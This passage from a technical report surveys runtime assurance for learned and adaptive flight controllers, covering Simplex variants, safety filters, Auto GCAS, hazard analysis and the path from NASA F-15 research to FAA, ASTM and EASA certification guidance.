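These thresholds are correct only if the model is accurate. If the real deviation grows 10% faster, so that $dx/dt=1.1x+u$, the backup can recover only deviations below 0.909, and a monitor that gives the learned controller full authority should switch at 0.719. If it waited until 0.809, a bad command could take the deviation to 1.008 by the next check.

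Damage to the backup's own controls has a similar effect. If a jammed surface reduces the backup's authority by a fifth, the backup can recover only from deviations below 0.8, and a monitor set to 0.809 would switch too late. Wang and colleagues designed their version of Simplex for this kind of physical failure.

If a sensor's error has a known limit, lowering the threshold by that limit allows for it. For example, if the measured deviation may be wrong by up to 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.759. But no fixed margin protects against a sensor that sticks at 0.5 while the aircraft rolls over.

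#### How long recovery takes

The backup is guaranteed to recover the aircraft from any state in the recoverable region, but not within any particular time. It needs about a second to reduce a deviation of 0.81 to 0.5, but more than six seconds to reduce one of 0.999 to the same level, which may be too long for an aircraft near the ground.

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing backup designs for ignoring such deadlines, and proposes a method that guarantees recovery within the deadline from as large a region as possible. In the worked example, requiring a return to 0.5 within three seconds would shrink the region to 0.975 and lower the switching threshold from 0.809 to 0.787.

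### What engineers have to verify

Later designs keep the idea of a recoverable region but change how much of the work engineers do before flight and how much the computer does during it. Runtime assurance is the general name for these designs, which use a trusted monitor and backup to bound a function that nobody has fully verified.

| Design | What engineers verify before flight | What the computer works out in flight | Where it tends to fail |
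|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed region | The backup and its whole region | Whether the next state is in the region | The region is too small |
| Simulated backup | The simulation and a small safe region where recovery ends | The backup's path from the next state | The forecast is wrong or late |
| Safety filter | That a safe command always exists, and the method for finding it | The safe command closest to the learned one | The computer finds no answer in time |
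| Black-box Simplex | The checker and the first safe plan | Whether each proposed plan is safe | The stored plan goes out of date |
| Neural Simplex | The backup, its region and the rule for returning control | When the network may fly again | Control switches back and forth |

#### Precomputed regions

A precomputed region leaves the computer little to do in flight. Most of the difficulty is in finding a Lyapunov function or a similar proof beforehand. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, functions that prove the system under backup control will never cross from the recoverable region into an unsafe state.

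These methods become harder to apply with more state variables, and they tend to miss recoverable states. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a single fixed ellipsoid poorly fits the curved, lopsided regions of attraction of nonlinear systems. The ellipsoid also has to hold in the worst conditions, so the monitor switches to the backup too early in all others.

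The proof also assumes that the monitor and backup keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must run in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they run on would remove the protection. NASA's engineers avoided one form of this problem by keeping the F-15's monitors off the research computer.

#### Simulating the backup

Engineers can avoid mapping the whole region by having the computer test one state at a time. The computer predicts the state that the learned command would produce, then simulates the backup from there for a few seconds. It accepts the command if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and finishes in a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as a steady circle at a safe height. If the terrain or the aircraft's weight changes, engineers need to supply new data instead of a new proof.

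A simulated forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, and because it tests only separate moments, it might miss a brief limit violation between them. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) makes the switching decision in real time using reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the aircraft might reach. Jäger and colleagues warn that such calculations add a small safety margin at every step, and that these margins can build up until the backup takes over far too soon. The calculations may also finish too late to be useful.

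The US Air Force has fielded a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). On the F-16, its backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot in May 2016. He had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was making a third call for him to recover when the system pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The F-35 also uses Auto GCAS, according to DVIDS's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*.

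Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on that study, the designers considered the system free from nuisance if it started a recovery only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late.

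Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speed or high angle of attack, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. These exceptions prevent harmful recoveries but leave the pilot without protection.

Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a simulated backup can work in service, though it guards against only one hazard and supervises human pilots. The tutorial gives its reliability as 98%. If that means it works on 98 of every 100 occasions, it is an excellent last resort for an unconscious pilot. But if an equally reliable backup supervised a network that made a fatal mistake every 1,000 hours, about one mistake would get through every 50,000 hours, which is too often for civil aircraft, where the target is one in a billion hours.

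#### Safety filters

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible, where Simplex would replace it altogether. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The computer then finds

$$u=\arg\min_u\|u-u_L\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

The constraint lets the margin $h$ shrink, but more and more slowly as $h$ approaches zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets how late the filter intervenes.

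With $h=1-x^2$ and $\alpha=5$ in the worked example, the filter permits any command up to 0.325 at a deviation of 0.8, so a learned command of 0.3 passes unchanged. At 0.9 the highest permitted command is −0.37. The filter replaces the learned command with that value, whereas the backup in a Simplex design would apply its full command of −1.

Engineers have to show that a permitted command exists at every state in the safe region. Jäger and colleagues note that actuator limits or conflicting constraints can leave the filter with no solution, and that the search for one may take too long for some kinds of aircraft model.

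Sources disagree about whether filters make the controls chatter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recommends filters partly because their commands vary smoothly, unlike those of a switch. Jäger and colleagues say that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can turn the constraint on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators. Both can be right, because a smooth filter still passes on sensor noise. In the example, an error of 0.01 in a deviation of 0.9 changes the permitted command by about 0.07, and a larger $\alpha$ would increase the effect.

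*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* avoids the search by calculating the blend of pilot and backup commands directly. The computer simulates the backup to find how close the aircraft is to the edge of its safe region, then uses the result to set a number $\lambda$ between 0 (full pilot control) and 1 (full backup control). Jäger and colleagues object that such mixtures are hard to verify, because two safe commands may cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal mixture goes straight ahead. The 14 flight-test scenarios in *Guardrails* are too few to rule this out.

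#### Black-box Simplex

In the black-box Simplex of Mehmood and colleagues, the backup only proposes plans for reaching safety. At each step, a verified checker examines the learned controller's next command together with the plan that would follow it. If the pair passes, the computer carries out the command and stores the plan. If the pair fails or the checker runs out of time, the aircraft follows the plan stored at the previous step.

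The aircraft therefore always has a plan that passed the check, provided it started with one. But the checker approved that plan based on the conditions at the time. A gust, another aircraft or a newly jammed control surface could make the plan unsafe before the aircraft finishes following it.

#### Returning control to the network

Simplex also needs a rule for switching back to the learned controller. An unlatched design does this as soon as the danger condition clears. In the worked example, a tenth of a second of the backup's full command would reduce a deviation of 0.81 to 0.79. A bad learned controller could then take over and push the deviation back up, so control could switch between the two many times in a few seconds.

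A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets a minimum time under the backup, long enough for the system to settle. On the F-15, only the pilot could re-engage the network.

The Neural Simplex architecture, from Phan and colleagues, retrains the network while the backup is in control, then returns control to it. Engineers do not have to verify the retrained network if the safety argument never relied on the original one. They still have to verify the rule for returning control, because each return puts the aircraft back under the network's control.

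### The Air Force programme with Barron Associates

The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for a three-year programme to apply runtime assurance to complex autonomous aircraft. Barron Associates led the work. Its 2014 poster names Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University as the starting point and does not mention NASA's F-15.

The firm had in mind groups of unmanned aircraft, some with wings that change shape in flight. Such aircraft use advanced software at several levels to control attitude, follow a path, manage the flight and plan the mission. Each level would have its own monitor and backup.

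Switching one control level to its backup can disrupt another level. For example, if the attitude controller reverts to a backup that turns more gently, the aircraft may stray from the path set by the guidance software above it and trigger the guidance monitor. Barron Associates proposed to control this with contracts, each stating what a level guarantees under certain assumptions. The attitude level would guarantee stable flight and accurate tracking if the guidance commands were valid. The guidance level would guarantee a safe position if the levels below it stayed within their constraints. The monitors would check these contracts in flight.

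The contracts also let engineers analyse one level at a time, but in 2014 the contracts for mission planning were still marked "TBD". Planning involves discrete choices, such as which town to survey first, and the team had not yet worked out how to analyse those choices together with the physics of flight.

Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller, who also worked on the barrier certificates of Yang and colleagues, helped write the programme's 2015 technical report on "highly adaptive flight control systems". *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites the report.

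### The Have Leash hazard analysis

Runtime assurance can also fail through the connections between its parts. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, looked for such failures in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a test aircraft into formation with a piloted one. The test aircraft would be either the X-62 VISTA or a specially equipped Learjet, and it would have three layers of protection:

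- a safety filter to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area
- an envelope monitor that returned control to a pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as sideslip or load
- a safety pilot on board who could take over at any time

The team asked what would happen if each signal between the parts of the system was wrong, missing, early, late, too long or too short. This can reveal a dangerous combination even when every component works as designed.

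The network and the filter would both use the lead aircraft's position report, so a wrong position could send the test aircraft towards its leader and also make the filter treat the approach as safe. The envelope monitor would not catch the error, since it checked only the test aircraft's own motion. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required both aircraft to check that the reported values were reasonable. They also required each report to contain measurements from a single moment, and the test aircraft to tolerate short delays.

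The safety pilot's view from the cockpit would be the last independent check on the network. To preserve that view, the test aircraft was to stay level with or below its leader when they were within 500 feet of each other. But this was one of the "soft" constraints, which the network would learn to respect in training and the filter would not enforce, so the pilot's view depended partly on the network's own behaviour.

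The layers could also interfere with one another. A sharp turn to avoid a collision might exceed the envelope monitor's limits, and the monitor would then give the pilot control mid-turn. Hobbs and colleagues required the filter to stay within the aircraft's limits, but left open how much margin it would need. They also called for a check before the network engaged, in effect a check that the starting state was recoverable, because a filter can't prevent a collision if the test starts with the aircraft too close together.

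The analysis identifies ways the system could fail, but it does not estimate how likely they are. Hobbs and colleagues left the designers to set acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. AI has since flown the X-62 in other tests. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that in one 2026 experiment the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights.

### Checking certificates in flight

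Recent research tries to make recoverable regions less conservative by doing more of the calculation during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as separating a learned controller's capability from its authority. The controller may output any command, but its authority to act depends on what the monitor can establish at that moment.

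Jäger and colleagues calculate regions in advance for several backup controllers under different conditions. During operation, the computer combines the regions that apply to the present conditions and picks the most suitable backup. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. They tested the method on a wheeled robot, which has far simpler motion than an aircraft and can usually stop. The F-15's network updated every 12.5 milliseconds, so the slowest decision would have taken about a third of a cycle.

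*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a method that needs an accurate model only of the recovery mode. The main controller can act freely as long as a certified switch to recovery remains available. This helps when engineers understand the backup much better than the system at its limits. It helps less after damage, because damage also changes how the aircraft responds to the backup.

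*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) addresses the burden of constant checking. Engineers calculate beforehand how long each check stays valid, and the computer schedules the next check accordingly. In the worked example, the worst possible command would take 0.69 seconds to make an aircraft unrecoverable if it started with no deviation, but only about 0.1 seconds if it started with a deviation of 0.8. The computer could therefore check rarely near the centre of the region and often near its edge. Engineers would still need a sound model to calculate those times.

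#### When the check is only probably right

Some monitors estimate whether a command is safe with a statistical test or a learned model. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that this can fail badly if the learned controller may try again after a rejection. Suppose that the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands. If its errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe command is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50:

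$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx0.40,\qquad 1-(1-0.05)^{50}\approx0.92$$

The controller need not be trying to defeat the monitor. Many planners propose several options and use the first that passes.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the monitor to compute a set of safe commands before it sees any proposal. If the set contains no unsafe command, the learned controller cannot find one there, however many times it tries. They prove that the resulting safety bound holds for any learned controller, even if someone replaces it during operation. The proof assumes that the learned controller can reach the actuators only through the monitor and that engineers have certified the backup.

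If each set has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unsafe command and the monitor computes ten sets a second, the bound on the total risk still reaches 3.6% after an hour. Wan and colleagues recommend making the check exact, so that only the aircraft's state remains uncertain.

That uncertainty sets a limit of its own. Suppose that two states require different decisions but produce similar sensor readings. Wan and colleagues prove that

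$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge1$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the risk of approving something unsafe, $\beta$ is the chance of failing to approve a useful command when it is safe, and $\delta$ measures how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and engineers accept a 1% risk, $\beta$ must be at least 0.89. The monitor would then approve the useful command at most 11% of the time, even in the state where it was safe. A better learned controller would not change this, but better sensors would.

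## From research practice to recommendations and standards

A civil manufacturer gains little from bounding a learned controller unless a regulator will accept the monitor and backup as evidence of safety. Starting in 2008, engineers at NASA, the FAA and their contractors tried to work out what that evidence should be. The standards organisation ASTM published the first standard for it in 2017. Most of these engineers arrived at a design like the F-15's without citing it.

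### Asking less of the controller, or watching it in flight

In 2008, Jacklin concluded that engineers could not show an adaptive controller to be reliable enough in every condition and after every failure. He thought they could either limit what the controller has to do, so they could test it against narrower, more specific requirements, or deploy it with online tools that continually assess its performance.

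Jacklin had found weaknesses in both usual ways to check a controller beforehand. In simulation, the number of parameter combinations grows too fast to test them all. Three parameters with five possible values each need $5^3=125$ runs (Jacklin prints $3^5$, or 243, which appears to be a slip), and ten such parameters need nearly ten million. NASA's Langley Research Center had a tool, RASCLE, that found unstable cases sooner by searching in the direction where stability fell fastest, but such a search can't prove that no faults remain.

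A Lyapunov stability proof can show that the aircraft will eventually return to its intended state, but not how soon, and a controller that learns too slowly may be useless. The proof also relies on a model of the aircraft, which may no longer be valid if the aircraft is damaged. Jacklin adds that certification officials may give little credit to a proof that only control specialists understand.

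Learning can also go wrong once the controller has nearly removed the tracking error, because the remaining changes are about as small as the sensor noise and the algorithm may start adjusting to the noise. Engineers can add small deliberate control movements to give the algorithm something useful to learn from, but these make the aircraft track less accurately. They can instead stop the learning when errors are small, as the F-15's dead zones did.

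Jacklin suggests that adaptive software might qualify for a less demanding safety category if it acted only when the pilot switched it on. His example is a Cirrus light aircraft whose Garmin autopilot has a wings-level button. The autopilot can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch, but it is certified as a tool for the pilot, not as an automatic adaptive controller. Pilot activation would suit a disoriented pilot with time to press a button better than one whose aircraft has just lost part of a wing.

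He describes two NASA tools for online assessment. The Confidence Tool uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how far engineers can trust a neural network's output. Its developers designed it for networks trained in advance, then extended it to networks that learn in operation. NASA tested it on the F-15. The other tool measured the stability margins of the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle, during flight. It added small elevator and rudder movements at chosen frequencies and calculated the margins from the vehicle's response. The results agreed well with simulation. Bosworth, who helped develop the X-38 method, later suggested adding a measure of stability margin to the F-15's learning.

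Jacklin does not specify a backup controller to take over when one of these tools gives a bad result, but he explains why a second adaptive controller would be a poor cross-check. Two controllers built differently may take different paths to the same final state, so a disagreement along the way does not necessarily mean that either is faulty.

### The FAA's study of adaptive systems

The FAA published the report by Wilkinson and colleagues in April 2016, but much of the work was older. NASA Langley had written up its part by February 2012. The three Honeywell engineers who did the rest had already published *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (2013) for NASA. The 2016 text still describes a revised safety standard as expected in 2014.

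Honeywell's recommendations therefore probably came before those in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a NASA study by the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT. Bhattacharyya and colleagues identify the central barrier to certification as the assumption that engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it enters operation. They sort adaptive and intelligent algorithms by approach and list the certification gaps for each.

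Wilkinson and colleagues also decided that adaptive systems were too varied to assess together, so they studied one hypothetical flight controller. It learns on board by comparing the aircraft's response with a model, but its new settings take effect only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. This design is more cautious than that of the F-15's network, whose output kept changing while it was engaged.

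#### Constraints before code

Even this controller is hard to test under DO-178B. A learned setting can take infinitely many values within its permitted range, and testers can't easily say what output to expect from a controller whose state depends on its whole operating history. Wilkinson and colleagues call the difficulty of testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis".

They therefore recommend constraining the architecture and the permitted adaptation before anyone writes the software. Engineers would specify when adaptation may begin, what range each learned value may occupy, and how the system detects and responds to a value outside that range. The engineers would use mathematical models and formal methods, which prove properties of a design by logic, to show that these constraints make the system safe. The ordinary software process would then only have to show that the program implements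 the constraints correctly.

The proposal also needs two techniques that did not exist. One would group learned values into a manageable number of classes, so that testing one value could represent testing its whole class. The other would measure how much of the range of learned values the tests had covered. Grouping is hard because even a coarse division can produce too many combinations. If a network has 23 weights and engineers divide each into only two ranges, there are $2^{23}$ combinations, or about 8.4 million.

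#### The safety objectives

Wilkinson and colleagues set five safety objectives for the system as a whole. The F-15 had some counterpart to each of them:

| Objective | Techniques recommended | F-15 counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Show during development that learning is stable and converges | Proofs, analytical models, formal methods | A proof that errors and weights stay bounded |
| Check this during operation | Confidence Tool, limits on inputs and learned values, monitors with recovery logic | Weight limits, safety monitors, reversion |
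| Let the algorithm control the aircraft only when appropriate | Engagement logic, health monitoring | Manual engagement, automatic disengagement |
| Avoid unsafe jolts at the handover | Fading, learning before engagement | Limits on the jolt, apparently without a fade |
| Avoid learning from noise or drifting away from a good solution | Dead bands, Bayesian updates | Dead zones |

The list omits a limit on the controller's output command, which was the F-15's main defence against a hardover. Limits on learned values are a weaker substitute if they run in the same computer as the learning, as the F-15's weight limits did.

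Nor would meeting the fifth objective ensure good handling, since one of the F-15's dead zones had blocked learning that the aircraft needed.

#### The unfinished table

In Appendix C, the team tried to explain why each objective of DO-178B and DO-178C was difficult to meet for its hypothetical controller, and how a developer might meet it. The team ran out of resources before finishing, and for some objectives it couldn't decide whether an adaptive system posed any special difficulty.

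This weakens one of the report's more encouraging conclusions, that regulators do not need to make major changes to the existing framework. Wilkinson and colleagues checked only part of that framework, against a controller that nobody had built. They acknowledge that some of the necessary analysis tools were missing, and recommend trying the whole method on a real adaptive system, including flight tests.

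### Cheap autopilots for small aircraft

Another group, from the University of Tulsa, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the FAA, wanted runtime assurance because certified autopilots cost too much. Their paper, *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016), concerns autopilots for aircraft under Part 23, the section of US regulations that covers small aeroplanes.

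Loss of control caused more than 40% of fatal accidents in American general aviation. An FAA and industry committee had estimated that autopilots would halve such accidents at night and in cloud. But even a simple autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, which was sometimes more than the aircraft was worth. Cheaper autopilots existed but lacked the development evidence that certification requires.

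Hook and colleagues propose leaving the cheap autopilot uncertified and adding a certified monitor that can disconnect it, with the pilot as the backup. If a failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and any hardware or software recovery system must meet Level A. For the pilot, the evidence of competence is a licence. This case favours reversion because the aircraft is undamaged and the pilot could fly it before the autopilot was installed.

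One outline of the safety argument has four parts. The pilot is responsible for the aircraft and is trained to fly it. Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time. The autopilot may not operate outside a region where the aircraft is known to be controllable. A monitor must disconnect the autopilot early enough for the pilot to keep the aircraft inside that region.

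Even with a monitor, Hook and colleagues want developers to have at least some evidence that the autopilot works in part of the flight envelope, under stated assumptions such as reliable sensor data. They also want developers to instrument the autopilot's code so that the monitor can follow its calculations.

In early trials, researchers fed a small unmanned aircraft's autopilot deliberately unreliable position data. A monitor compared each position with the previous one and gave control to a human pilot when the change was too large. It tripped several times in every flight, and these handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying. The team concluded that the system needed to alert the pilot promptly and forcefully, since a pilot can't act as a backup without knowing that the autopilot has disconnected.

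#### Allowing for the pilot's reaction time

Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, developed the idea for the FAA. They show how the pilot's reaction time changes the point at which a monitor must act, using an aircraft that can only roll:

$$\dot\phi=p,\qquad \dot p=u-2p$$

Here $\phi$ is the bank angle in degrees, $p$ the roll rate in degrees per second, and $u$ the control command, which can reach 90 deg/s² in either direction. The term $-2p$ represents the air's resistance to the roll. The aircraft is safe while its bank angle stays within 90 degrees.

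If the monitor disconnects the autopilot and the pilot does nothing, the aircraft rolls a further $p/2$ degrees before the air stops it. If the pilot immediately applies full opposite control, it rolls a further

$$\frac{p}{2}-22.5\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{p}{45}\right)$$

Skoog and Hook also work out the case of a pilot who reacts after half a second. The table applies their equations to an aircraft rolling at 60 degrees per second away from level, and adds a pilot who takes two seconds:

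| Pilot's response | Further roll | Latest safe bank angle for disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Full correction at once | 10.9° | 79.0° |
| Full correction after 0.5 s | 21.0° | 68.9° |
| Full correction after 2 s | 29.5° | 60.5° |
| None | 30.0° | 60.0° |

If the pilot reacts half a second late, the aircraft banks about ten degrees further. After two seconds the air has stopped almost all of the roll, and the pilot's correction reduces the bank by only half a degree. An engineer who expects a surprised pilot might as well set the monitor for a pilot who does nothing. A real aircraft would still need the pilot soon afterwards, because at 90 degrees of bank it would start to descend and gain speed. This model leaves out both effects.

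Skoog and Hook report a proposal for flight tests in a Cessna R182 with much tighter limits than the F-15's Pick-a-Limit, which allowed 90 degrees of bank even in its narrow envelope. The monitor would disconnect the autopilot if the aircraft exceeded 30 degrees of bank or 1.25 g, or was less than five seconds from a speed limit. These limits would barely restrict an autopilot for routine flight, which never needs a steep bank. But they would stop an adaptive controller from helping an aircraft that damage had already rolled past 30 degrees.

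A more ambitious version of the monitor would first try to correct the autopilot's commands and disconnect the autopilot only if that failed. This is closer to the F-15's floating limiter, which clamped a command before disengaging the network. Skoog and Hook suggest building the simpler version first, since the more ambitious one might not be worth its extra cost and complexity.

Hook and colleagues also report that the FAA was interested in adaptive autopilots that could keep control after a surface failed. Nobody had yet certified one, and they thought runtime assurance might be the way to do it. But the pilot is a weaker backup here, since the same failure may make the aircraft impossible to fly by hand.

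### The ASTM standard

ASTM published the first edition of standard F3269 in September 2017 for unmanned aircraft. In July 2021 it approved a revision that widened the title to aircraft systems in general, and it lists that edition as active. The revised standard uses "complex function" for anything that developers have not put through accepted aviation assurance. A complex function might be a learned controller, a car part with a long service record, or a program whose source code is unavailable.

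ASTM surrounds the complex function with four components that do need assurance:

- **Input manager.** It checks incoming data before the other components use them, partly by testing whether independent measurements agree. A climb rate from satellite navigation, for example, should match the change in barometric altitude.
- **Safety monitor.** It watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and decides which source should be in control.
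- **Switch.** It passes on one output, from the source that the monitor has chosen.
- **Recovery function.** It produces commands meant to keep the aircraft safe, possibly with reduced capability.

A person may replace either the complex function or the recovery function. The monitor may also return control to the complex function once that function behaves acceptably again, which the F-15's software could not do.

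ASTM separates the limit that the aircraft must not cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In Skoog and Hook's example, the limit is 90 degrees of bank, and the threshold that allows a half-second reaction is 68.9 degrees at the example's roll rate. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system, even if the complex function caused it, because the other components exist to contain that function.

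#### The level of assurance

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning of the working group that revised the standard. The designer first determines the assurance level the complex function would need without protection. The components that bound it must then meet that level. If a flight controller would need Level A, its monitor, switch and recovery function must meet Level A.

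In return, the complex function can fly without the usual DO-178C evidence. Its developer may also be able to improve it after certification without repeating most of the process, because the safety argument does not depend on the details of its code. That would be useful for a learned controller, which engineers may want to retrain often.

If an operating condition lacks a suitable monitor or recovery function, the designer must develop what is missing or prohibit operation in that condition. The recovery function may perform less well than the complex function, but it must be safe in every condition where the complex function operates.

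F3269 is therefore a poor fit for a network meant to save an aircraft that no conventional backup could fly. Nagarajan and colleagues warn against treating runtime assurance as a way to certify a complex flight controller, because it assures the safety of the operation, not of the controller.

Designers can use several monitors, each selecting its own recovery function, but the switch must receive a single clear choice. The standard does not prescribe how to make that choice, and Nagarajan and colleagues ask for more research on how to resolve conflicts between monitors. For instance, a collision monitor might select a climb while a stall monitor selects a nose-down recovery.

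#### A neural network in the appendix

Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy contributed one of the standard's examples, a neural adaptive controller for an unmanned aircraft. It controls the aircraft's position and attitude, and a multi-layer network learns the difference between the model used to design the controller and the aircraft's actual behavior. The F-15's network similarly corrected for errors in dynamic inversion.

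A human safety pilot provides the protection by watching for bad behaviour and taking over, as on AirSTAR. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the prevailing practice in flight tests of autonomous vehicles, and report that the architecture had been used to fly an experimental aircraft over two decades. The example fits the standard's definitions, but much of its protection comes from an alert person and a test area, which an aircraft in everyday service may not have. ASTM treats flight beyond the operator's sight as a separate case.

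Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, contributed an example closer to a commercial product, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Its first backup is an automatic recovery function, and its second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. In a third example, from the German Aerospace Center, a monitor ends the flight of an unmanned cargo aircraft if it leaves its permitted area. Ending the flight is an acceptable backup only because the aircraft carries no people and stays away from populated areas.

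### What regulators accept

FAA employees helped write several of these documents, but that does not make them FAA policy. Both of the FAA's own research reports carry a notice that they are not policy. The FAA normally recognises an outside standard through an advisory circular, which tells manufacturers that following the standard is one acceptable way to meet a regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues list such circulars for DO-178B and for ARP-4754A, the guidelines for developing whole aircraft systems. ASTM states in the 2021 edition of F3269 that no accepted formal guidance yet existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. Skoog and Hook write that only discussions with the FAA could settle whether their automatic disconnect was certifiable.

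Regulators have since concentrated on models that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its March 2024 guidance on machine learning to models frozen at the time of approval. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first formal proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE likewise restricted the first edition of their joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, to models trained offline.

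ASTM F3269 lets a monitor and backup stand in for evidence that the complex function lacks. EASA's 2024 guidance gives them less credit. Under that guidance, the applicant must first produce evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished model. If some risk remains, the applicant may then reduce it by monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup.

A network like the F-15's therefore fell outside the European guidance, no matter how good its limiter was. The fixed network that flew on the same aircraft in 1999 would have suited the guidance better. Its developers would still have had to justify their training data, and doing so might have exposed the mistake about the shape of the engine nozzles.

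### How much came from the F-15

If the later documents descended from the F-15 flights, their authors might be expected to cite the project when they explain why a monitor and backup should work. Only Jacklin comes close:

| Document | Main sources for monitoring or reversion | Use of the F-15 work |
|---|---|---|
| Jacklin, 2008 | NASA's Confidence Tool and X-38 method | Cites the F-15 test of the Confidence Tool |
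| Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016 | Rushby's papers on runtime certification | Papers in a literature list; Confidence Tool recommended |
| Hook and colleagues, 2016 | Air Force programme, Auto GCAS | None cited |
| Skoog and Hook, 2019 | Air Force programme, reachability theory, safety kernels | None cited |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Simplex, Air Force programme | None cited |

The Confidence Tool is the clearest link between the F-15 research and later recommendations. NASA tested it on the aircraft, Jacklin recommended it in 2008, and Wilkinson and colleagues, citing Jacklin's paper, included it among their techniques. But the tool only estimates how far to trust the network and does not limit commands or return control to the baseline laws.

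Wilkinson and colleagues based their hypothetical controller on five other programmes, including the F-111 Mission Adaptive Wing and a small-scale NASA transport model. But they cite a guide to verifying neural networks from the Institute for Scientific Research, which had written the F-15 network's software. Some of the F-15 project's testing experience may have reached the FAA through that guide.

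NASA's adaptive-control research also had an indirect influence through Rushby. His work on certifying for the unexpected was part of a three-year project that started in January 2008 under NASA's Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control programme, which studied how to keep damaged aircraft flying. Wilkinson and colleagues cite his papers for the objective of checking stability during operation. By 2011, however, Rushby was recommending Sha's Simplex architecture for the protection itself.

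Nagarajan and colleagues trace the ASTM standard from Simplex in 1998, through the Air Force Research Laboratory's work from 2013, to the papers on small-aircraft autopilots. Barron Associates, which developed the Air Force's framework, also gives Simplex as its starting point. So does Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), in which a monitor slows or stops a vehicle when it predicts that a learned system will steer too far off course. Seto and colleagues published Simplex eight years before the F-15's network first altered a command in flight, so it can't have come from the F-15's learning flights.

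NASA's Dryden centre, since renamed Armstrong, flew the F-15 but contributed to the standard through other work. It employed Mark Skoog, who had worked on automatic collision avoidance for fighters. The centre's later Traveler project developed a system with several monitors, and Nagarajan and colleagues say this work influenced the 2021 rules on choosing between monitors. Engineers at the centre may also have passed on lessons from the F-15 in conversation, which a list of references would not show.

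The floating limiter had little apparent influence on later recommendations and standards. In ASTM's architecture, a switch selects either the complex function's output or a recovery function's output. The F-15's limiter could also clamp the network's command without replacing it. A designer could fit the clamp into the standard by describing it as a recovery function, but neither ASTM's definitions nor the FAA's five objectives call for a clamp.

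The idea of using a small trusted program to guard a larger untrusted one is older than both Simplex and the F-15 project. Skoog and Hook cite Rushby's 1986 paper *Kernels for Safety*, written 13 years before NASA first flew a neural network on the F-15.
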